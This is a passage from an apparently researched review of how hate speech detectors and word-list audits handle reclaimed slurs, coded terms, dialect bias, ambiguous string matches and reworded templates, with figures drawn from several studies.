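In more than half of the texts, both annotators thought the wording itself showed that the author was a member of the group, for example by using "us". No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on these texts, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models were especially likely to misjudge them. But the published figures imply that only 15 of these 464 texts were harmful, and F1 tends to be low when so few texts are harmful. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this set, compared with about 80% overall, so it seems to have made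 some use of the wording.

The models also relied too much on which of the eight slurs a text contained. When the prompt didn't mention the author, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores, compared with no more than 5% for the annotators' scores. Giving the models more context reduced this dependence.

### Disagreement within a community

Chance and colleagues doubted that members of a group would agree about reclaimed slurs. They collected 300 English posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). Annotators from the communities concerned chose which word to judge. Six people labelled the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. The researchers then interviewed seven of the 21 annotators.

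Annotators judged whether each slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what purpose it served in the post. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

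| Word | Would report a member | Would report an outsider | Agreement, member | Agreement, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The identity of a post's author mattered here too, but the annotators disagreed about which posts to report. They agreed most about whether a slur was derogatory, but even on that question alpha never exceeded 0.33. Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Other posts used the b-word to mean a dog or the f-word to mean a cigarette, not as slurs.

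Much of the contrast with QueerReclaimLex probably arises because the two studies asked different questions. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues asked participants what they would want a platform to do. Annotators can apply a definition consistently and still disagree about what the rules should be. Neither sample represents a whole community, since both teams recruited through networks for people who work in AI.

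Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when the author belonged to the group the slur targets and 0.14 when the author was an outsider. They conclude that Perspective effectively scores posts as if outsiders wrote them. It gave no n-word post a score below 0.40, which supports that view. But the small gap for outsiders doesn't show that Perspective could tell their posts apart. Annotators agreed so little about outsiders' n-word posts that giving them all a score of about 0.54 would probably have done as well.

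*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a follow-up study, tested eight newer systems, four of them built for moderation, on the same posts. It compared each system's answers with the annotators' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement was close to chance overall and mostly below chance for the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

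The n-word comparison is an unreliable test of the systems, because the annotators' agreement about reclamation was also slightly below chance. A majority among six votes could easily change with six different annotators. But 73% of the individual answers described the n-word as reclaimed when the annotators assumed a group member had written the post, so flagging nearly all of these posts conflicts with most of the answers.

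Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the systems that accept them. This improved some systems and made others, including Llama 3, worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still below the score of about 0.74 it would have got by labelling every post as reclaimed.

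### MultiPRIDE and the author's biography

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of whether information about a post's author helps systems recognise reclaimed terms. Nineteen teams competed to build systems that decide whether a post uses an LGBTQ+ term in a reclaimed way. The data consisted of 4,983 social media texts, each labelled by five people from a pool of 165 native speakers. In a second version of the Italian and Spanish tasks, systems could also read the author's profile biography.

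| Language | Texts | Reclaimed | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best F1, text only | Best F1, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 | Not tested |

These F1 scores average the results for reclaimed and other posts, which hides how badly the systems did on reclaimed posts in English. The winning English system, which used Claude 4.5 Haiku, found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly labelled 45 other posts as reclaimed.

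The Italian scores are high partly because some words were enough to indicate whether a post was reclaimed. About three quarters of the non-reclaimed posts contained "trans", an identity term, not a slur. A respelling of an Italian slur for gay men, with two letters swapped, appeared only in reclaimed posts. The organisers had also searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find reclaimed uses, and they warn that systems may have learned to detect those words instead of recognising reclaimed uses.

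The scores don't measure over-flagging either, since a post that isn't reclaimed may be harmless. The labels also don't reflect only LGBTQ+ people's judgement, because the organisers tried to balance the annotators between people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who didn't. Some labels look wrong. For example, the writer of one English post marked as reclaimed uses a slur for trans people only as an abbreviation for a car's transmission.

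Biographies helped less than the organisers expected. Of the 24 systems with results both with and without the biography, including the organisers' own baselines, 15 did worse with it. The largest improvement was 0.03. Some teams blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". The result shows that profile text is a poor source of information about identity, but not how much reliable information would help.

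Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer identity more directly by having a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the author seemed to be affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. They trained a second model on these guesses and combined it with a detector of reclaimed slurs. In development tests, the combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary detector, and the differences could be due to chance. The ordinary detector also read the biographies, so the comparison tested the effect of adding the second model, not the effect of using biographies.

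### Should a detector know who is speaking?

Annotators in both studies judged the same words differently depending on who wrote them, which is a reason for detectors to consider identity too. Tedeschini and Fasulo argue that modelling users in more detail may still improve detection. Without any information about identity, a cautious platform will tend to remove posts by the people its rules on slurs are meant to protect.

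Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because such predictions support surveillance. Even asking users to state their identity would put some at risk, since people may have good reasons to hide that they are gay or trans. One interviewee said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". Users with such experiences have little reason to trust a platform with more information. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and misclassification, and in an ethical note with their code they rule out using the model to identify or expose anyone.

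A profile is also easy to fake. If a platform let members of a group use a slur freely, hostile posters could add a rainbow flag or pronouns to their biographies and keep using it.

Even a true statement of identity may not show whether a speaker can reclaim a slur. One trans interviewee associated the f-word with gay men who aren't trans, considered themselves an outsider to it, and did not reclaim it. A system given only the label "LGBTQ+" for this person would wrongly treat them as an insider. If six members of a community can't agree on which posts to report, a platform can't infer from membership alone which posts the community would accept.

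The objections seem decisive against guessing identity from profiles, especially as the guesses have not yet improved detection, but they are much weaker against using what authors choose to reveal in the post itself. In QueerReclaimLex, when the wording showed that the author was a member of the group and annotators assumed this was true, they judged only about 3% of the texts harmful. An outsider can fake that wording too, but the platform doesn't have to collect or store anything about the user.

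*Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) proposes cancelling a "hate speech" label if the text is about its author. This rule would protect people who call themselves a slur but miss most friendly uses between group members. In the posts that Chance and colleagues collected, annotators said the slur referred to the author in only 7% to 13% of their answers, depending on the word.

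An audit can avoid the privacy problem because no real user has to disclose anything. The auditor can ask annotators to imagine each kind of author, as both studies did, and state the same assumption in the detector's prompt.

### What a lexicon entry should record

For a fair test of reclaimed slurs, a lexicon needs example posts as well as notes on each word's harmless uses. An entry should record:

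- who has reclaimed the word, where, and which of its targets reject it
- spellings that differ in use, such as the n-word ending in "-a", which one interviewee said Black people more often reclaim, and the more hostile form ending in "-er"
- examples of reclaimed use, quotation, counter-speech, abuse by members and unrelated meanings
- the labels for each example if a member wrote it, if an outsider wrote it and if the author is unknown
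- how many annotators chose each label, how they relate to the group and what definition they used

Each word needs its own examples because rules for one don't carry over to another. In QueerReclaimLex, annotators were more tolerant of outsiders who quoted a slur. Chance and colleagues found that quotation made annotators much more likely to give different answers for members and outsiders when the word was the n-word, but slightly less likely when it was the b-word.

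Vote counts matter because a majority label doesn't show how much the members disagreed. Suppose six members judge two posts, and all six would leave up the first but only four would leave up the second. A detector that flags the first post is clearly wrong, but one that flags the second gives the same answer as two of the six members. An auditor could calculate the false-positive rate using only posts on which at least five of the six agree, and report separately how often the detector flags the rest.

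The auditor should also accept "depends on the author" as a correct answer when the labels for member and outsider authors differ and the text doesn't indicate which applies. If a detector can only output "hateful" or "harmless", the audit should report which label it assigns in these cases for each group's slurs. The auditor should report these results separately from the tests of identity terms, so that reclaimed slurs don't inflate the gaps between groups, as they did in Wang and Song's unmatched comparison.

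## What word lists miss, and how the choice of list changes the result

An auditor who searches with a lexicon finds only posts that contain one of its words, however good its notes are. Liartis and colleagues tested a version of their detector that could flag a tweet only if it contained a term from their vocabulary and Claude judged the term derogatory in that tweet. In English, 94% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 29% of the hateful tweets. It caught 29% in French and 30% in Greek. Without the vocabulary, Claude caught 76% of the hateful English tweets.

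A fuller list might catch more than 29%. The team removed "common slurs" from the vocabulary, a phrase that could mean ordinary swear words or the best-known slurs. But no list of slurs would catch a tweet that calls a man a terrorist because he is Muslim, and even a list of identity terms misses hate speech when the writer never names the group.

### Coded terms and new slurs

Coded terms are a problem for detectors as well as for lists. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English coded terms, mostly from the United States. One is "cosmopolitan", which some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". The researchers took 237 hateful templates from HateCheck and filled the blanks with ordinary group names, slurs or coded terms for Jewish people, trans people and racial minorities, mostly Black people. Perspective API scored the resulting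 7,665 sentences. On average, it rated the sentences with coded terms the least toxic, whichever kind of prejudice they expressed.

Those low scores may be right by Perspective's own standard. The service estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and most readers don't know the code. But a platform that wants to protect the people under attack needs to know what the writer meant.

Adding the glossary to an auditor's lexicon would help only partly. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most of its terms also have harmless meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. "Bankers", for example, usually refers to people who work in banking. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) treats this as a problem of telling a word's senses apart, and provides a large dataset of terms used in their coded sense. One term is "soy", which can mean the food or be used to call someone liberal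 and therefore weak.

Language models can identify some of these codes but may miss them unless prompted to look for hidden meanings. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 what each term meant, using several versions of the question. With no hint, it gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. When the prompt defined coded language and asked what the term "secretly" meant, the figure rose to 54.3%. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and newer models may have been trained on the published glossary. Still, an auditor testing a prompted language model should try it with and without an instruction to look for coded meanings.

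GPT-3 was also a poor source of new entries. When prompted for examples of coded language, it produced 45% of the glossary's terms. It produced 69% of those common in politics and other formal settings, but only 13% of those from online slang. A list built this way would have been weakest on the language people use on social media.

Coded terms can also stop working. In 1988, a group supporting George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who committed rape while on leave from prison. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that very conservative members of Congress were using his name that year. After critics publicly called the advertisement racist, the name no longer worked as a code, and soon the typical speaker who mentioned Horton was more liberal.

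New slurs cause similar trouble because they appear after developers have collected their training data. Fillies and Paschke (2025), in *Youth language and emerging slurs*, built separate test sets for emerging and established hate terms and used them to compare how three research models and one commercial model performed on each. They then trained a detector on youth language and used a third test set to check for overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. This check matters because a detector that has just learned a new slur may start flagging every sentence that resembles its training examples.

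Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, study language that young people find toxic and adults consider harmless. If only adults compile and check a word list, they will probably leave this language out, because they may not recognise that it belongs there.

### Bias against a dialect

Some bias isn't tied to any word that an auditor would put on a list. Sap and colleagues' 2019 study, mentioned earlier for its findings about annotators, also examined detectors trained on those annotators' labels. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), these detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African-American English or by people who identified as African American. In the same year as Sap's study, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that all the classifiers were biased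 against the dialect.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar pattern in toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model. On average, the model scored text in African-American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The second ratio may matter less, because a score that rises from 0.001 to 0.0088 is also 8.8 times as high, and neither score would come near a normal threshold. The paper also includes an interactive tool in which users move the threshold and see how an apparently neutral setting turns a difference in scores into discrimination.

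*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones, on texts in African American Language and matching texts in mainstream white English. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often scored the mainstream versions higher. Reward models don't detect hate speech, but they help shape the language models that platforms now use as detectors, so those detectors could pick up the same preference.

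A lexicon audit could miss dialect bias, because two posts with the same identity terms, or with none, may get different scores due to their grammar or everyday vocabulary. To test for this bias, an auditor can have speakers of the dialect write matching versions of the same posts and compare the scores, much as a swap test does with group names.

### Matching the wrong posts

Even a word that belongs on the list can match the wrong posts. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a detector wrongly flags harmless posts about the Luo of Kenya. A plain string match looks for the letters "luo" anywhere in a post, so it finds "fluoride" and "fluorescent". A whole-word match avoids those but still finds posts about people with the Chinese surname Luo. It also misses *Wajaluo*, a Swahili name for the Luo, because the prefix makes it a different word.

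| What the harmless posts contain | Posts | Wrongly flagged | Found by string match | Found by whole-word match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Luo", meaning the people | 400 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| *Wajaluo* | 200 | 10 | Yes | No |
| "Luo", the surname | 100 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "fluoride" or "fluorescent" | 1,300 | 13 | Yes | No |

Only the first two rows are about the Luo people, so the correct false-positive rate is 90 out of 600, or 15%. The string match gives 104 out of 2,000, or 5.2%. Suppose the same detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts about the Kikuyu, whose name rarely appears inside other words. The auditor will then conclude that the detector treats the Luo better than the Kikuyu, when it treats the Luo worse.

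The whole-word match gives 16.2%, which is close to the correct rate only because two errors nearly cancel. Including the surname posts lowers the figure, and leaving out the Swahili posts raises it. The auditor also won't notice that the detector flags 20% of the posts with "Luo" but only 5% of those with *Wajaluo*.

Human labels won't reveal the mistake if annotators record only whether a post is hateful, because they will correctly label a post about fluoride toothpaste as not hateful. They also need to record whether the post is about the group.

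A term can appear in several inflected forms and spellings, and an auditor has to look for them. Mendelsohn and colleagues needed more than 1,000 forms to cover their 340 terms. Liartis and colleagues instead reduced each word to its dictionary form before matching. When several entries overlapped, they kept the longest, and when different entries shared a dictionary form, they kept the one spelled most like the word in the post. They then used a language model to determine which sense applied, based on the whole text and the vocabulary's description of the word. An auditor who copies this method should use a different model from the one under test, because a model used for both may make the same mistakes in each role.

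Posts that mix languages are harder still. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) gave Perspective an English sentence that opened with a Hindi swear word. It scored only 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. An auditor who searches only for English swear words would miss the version with the Hindi one. *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer* (2025) tested detectors on German rap lyrics that switch between German and English. Training on both languages helped them recognise mixed-language hate and newly coined words.

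### Different words for the same group

Auditors can choose words in many ways, and the choice can determine the result. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research, and seven took words from the texts being studied. Other sources included lists from psychology, words chosen by hand, crowdworkers, census data and dictionaries. A paper could use several of these sources, and some papers gave no reason for their choices.

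Some lists contained the prejudice they were supposed to measure. A crowdsourced list for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled", so a text that often mentioned older women's wrinkles would seem to call them ugly. A list for housework included "mom", which guaranteed a link between housework and women. Other lists overlapped. In one study, the lists of typical Black and white surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

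To see how much the choice of list mattered, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close the words for women in each of six published lists were to unpleasant words. Some lists showed no clear difference between the genres, and others showed a large one. One list consisted of stereotypically female roles, such as "nanny" and "socialite", so it partly measured attitudes to those roles.

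In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the code from the original paper's description and reproduced most of its results, including the wide variation between lists of words for women. Both teams tested word embeddings, so their figures don't show how much the choice of list would change a hate speech audit. But the choice of words matters for detectors too, since Hartmann and colleagues found a much larger penalty for "gay" than for the LGBTQ+ label in their swap test.

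Results for slurs can depend just as much on which ones are tested. In Mendelsohn and colleagues' test, Perspective nearly always rated a sentence more toxic with the n-word than with "Black", so an auditor who tried only that slur would conclude that Perspective detects slurs well. But it gave slurs a lower average score than ordinary group names, and the difference was largest for antisemitic slurs. The researchers suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some of the slurs as words for a group.

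HateCheck could also make detectors look better than they are. For each group, Röttger and colleagues took the two or three slurs that users of the online lexicon Hatebase had reported most often. This makes the test realistic, but common slurs are also the most likely to appear in detectors' training data. Hatebase had no category for immigrants, so the team used a far-right European slur for refugees and an American one for Mexican immigrants. A detector trained mainly on American posts might recognize only the American one.

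The length of a list can change a result even if the detector treats every word the same way. Dixon and colleagues' measure adds up the gap between each term's error rate and the overall rate. If every gap is five percentage points, a list of 20 terms gives a total of 1.0 and a list of 50 gives 2.5. Dividing the total by the number of terms solves this. Wang and Song's measure compares each group with the others on the list, so its result depends on which groups are included. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the hate against women, 6% of the hate against immigrants and 1% of the hate against each of five other groups. The miss rate for women is 8.2 points above the average for the other groups if the list includes all seven, but only 4 points above if it includes only women and immigrants.

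### Rewording the templates

The sentences around the words matter too. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five of the templates that Jigsaw used to test Perspective and wrote 43 variations with roughly the same meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [group]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [group]". They dropped changes that a majority of a small group of language technology researchers rejected. They then ran the original and reworded templates through a toxicity detector based on RoBERTa and measured bias with Dixon and colleagues' two sums, which are higher when error rates differ more between groups.

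| Template | False positives: original | False positives: reworded | Missed toxicity: original | Missed toxicity: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name + adjective | 7.52 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
| "Being" + adjective | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| "You are" + adjective | 19.2 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Verb + adjective | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
| "Am" or "hate" + noun | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
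| All | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

Overall, rewording the templates cut the measured bias in false positives by 25% and raised the measured bias in missed toxicity by 127%. A company that accepted only detectors with a bias score below 2 for missed toxicity would approve this one on the original templates but reject it on the reworded ones. With the "being" template, rewording also changed which type of error showed more bias.

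The template "[name] is a [adjective] [group]" produces about 95% of the sentences because it has more blanks to fill, so the totals depend almost entirely on it. The extra sentences don't make it proportionally more informative than the other templates. An average that gave each template equal weight would be easier to defend.

Rewording had even larger effects on other kinds of model. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether a language model linked positive traits more strongly with men than with women. With the wording "[person] is [trait]", the model did so for 22% of the traits. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. In a test of models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias.

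The wording of the prompt also affects a prompted language model's results, as Wang and Song found when they added a definition of hate speech. They used 421 templates, so their results depend less on any one sentence than those of Seshadri and colleagues, who used five. But they computed their intervals by resampling those same templates, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty about how someone else would have worded the templates.

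### Looking for biased words without a list

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing words in advance. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, began with a weakness in Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, which reduces a detector's reliance on the identity terms in a list. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the 24 terms and trained a detector to find misogynistic tweets, its F1 score for those tweets fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Ordinary BERT scored 0.70. A list that omits the group under attack is clearly a poor basis for a correction, though some of the fall may be chance, because the penalty's results varied a lot between training runs.

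Their alternative discourages the detector from fixing on any single word. In a model like BERT, each layer builds a new representation of every word by drawing on the words around it. Attention weights determine how much it draws on each one. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of word $i$'s attention that goes to word $j$, the spread of that attention is its entropy:

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

In a four-word sentence, equal weights of 0.25 give the highest possible entropy, 1.39. Weights of 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 give 1.28. The researchers average the entropy over all the words in each layer $\ell$ to get $H^\ell$, and reward the model for keeping it high:

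$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\alpha\sum_\ell H^\ell$$

As before, $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the detector's mistakes and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula contains no identity terms, so it applies equally to words that nobody listed.

On English templates with words for women, the method raised BERT's BPSN AUC from 0.67 to 0.75, so BERT less often scored harmless sentences with these words above hateful sentences about somebody else. Kennedy's penalty with the complete list did slightly better, at 0.77. The new method needs no translated list, but in Italian it raised BERT's score only from 0.48 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

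Attention entropy can also help find suspicious words. Attanasio and colleagues trained an ordinary detector, averaged each word's entropy over the training posts and listed the words with the lowest averages. For English misogyny, the ten lowest included "girls", "stupid", "shut", "trying" and several sexual insults, but neither "woman" nor "women". Someone still has to decide that relying on "girls" is a likely bias, that relying on an insult may be justified and that "trying" is probably an accident of the data. A lexicon records these judgements. The researchers warn that the extracted lists may be incomplete and should only be a starting point.

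Ghosh and colleagues searched for biased words on a much larger scale, using 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they looked for words that appeared unusually often in tweets that Perspective rated toxic, then kept those more typical of that country than of the other six. This removed swear words common everywhere and left between 260 and 666 words per country.

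A word on one of these lists may have raised the score itself or just appeared beside words that did. To find out which, the researchers put each noun and name into 33 templates, such as "I really dislike [person]", and recorded how the scores changed. A clustering program then sorted the words into four groups by their effect on the scores.

| Effect on the templates' scores | Examples from India | Likely explanation |
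|---|---|---|
| Raises middling scores most | "muslim", "feminist" | Bias against a harmless word |
| Raises all scores to a high level | "morons", "bastards" | An insult that Perspective knows |
| Raises low scores but has less effect on high ones | "presstitute", an insult for journalists | An insult that it only partly recognises |
| Has little effect | "journalist", "congi", an insult for supporters of the Congress party | A harmless word or an insult it doesn't know |

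The last row shows why the method still needs local knowledge. Perspective reacted to "journalist" and "congi" in much the same way, so an auditor can't tell from its scores which of them is an insult. Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were, and collected five ratings for each of 250 words. Indian raters found the words in the first group no more offensive than those in the last, which supports the suspicion of bias.

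In Nigeria, though, raters found the words in the first group more offensive than those in the last, and slightly more offensive than those in the third. The first group included "feminist" and "africans" but also "maggot" and "junkie", so its average may combine ratings of real insults and harmless names. An outsider who assumed that Perspective was wrong about the whole group would have misjudged some words.

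The search can also miss slurs because it starts from tweets that Perspective already rates as toxic. It can find an unfamiliar slur only if people often use it alongside words that Perspective recognises, so a coded term that usually appears in polite sentences would never reach the second stage. Twitter's search for words that led to wrong flags, described earlier, avoided this problem by starting from human labels, but it looked only for over-flagging.

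### Making an audit less dependent on its list

Reporting results for each term is the simplest safeguard, because an average can hide the worst results. Each result should include the number of posts it is based on, so that readers don't mistake chance variation in a small sample for bias. Separate figures for each spelling and language would also have shown the difference between "Luo" and *Wajaluo*.

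The auditor should then check whether the conclusion holds with a different list. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing a list with alternatives for the same concept. A hate speech auditor could ask a second group of local people to compile their own list without seeing the first. An easier check is to leave out one term at a time and recalculate the result. If the gap between two groups disappears when a particular word is removed, the finding is about that word rather than the whole list.

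An auditor should vary the templates too. They can write several versions of each one, have native speakers check that the label stays the same, and report the range of results as well as the average. If the detector is a prompted language model, the auditor should repeat the test with a few reasonable prompts.

Other people can repeat these checks only if they have the words and the sentences. While collecting their 178 lists, Antoniak and Mimno found some buried in code and couldn't find one paper's full list. They want complete lists to be public and labeled with the experiments that used them. Auditors who hold back new coded terms can publish them after the test.

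Someone who knows the language should read a random sample of the matches before anyone calculates an error rate. In the invented search for "luo", about 70% of the matches would be about fluoride, fluorescent objects or people with the surname Luo.
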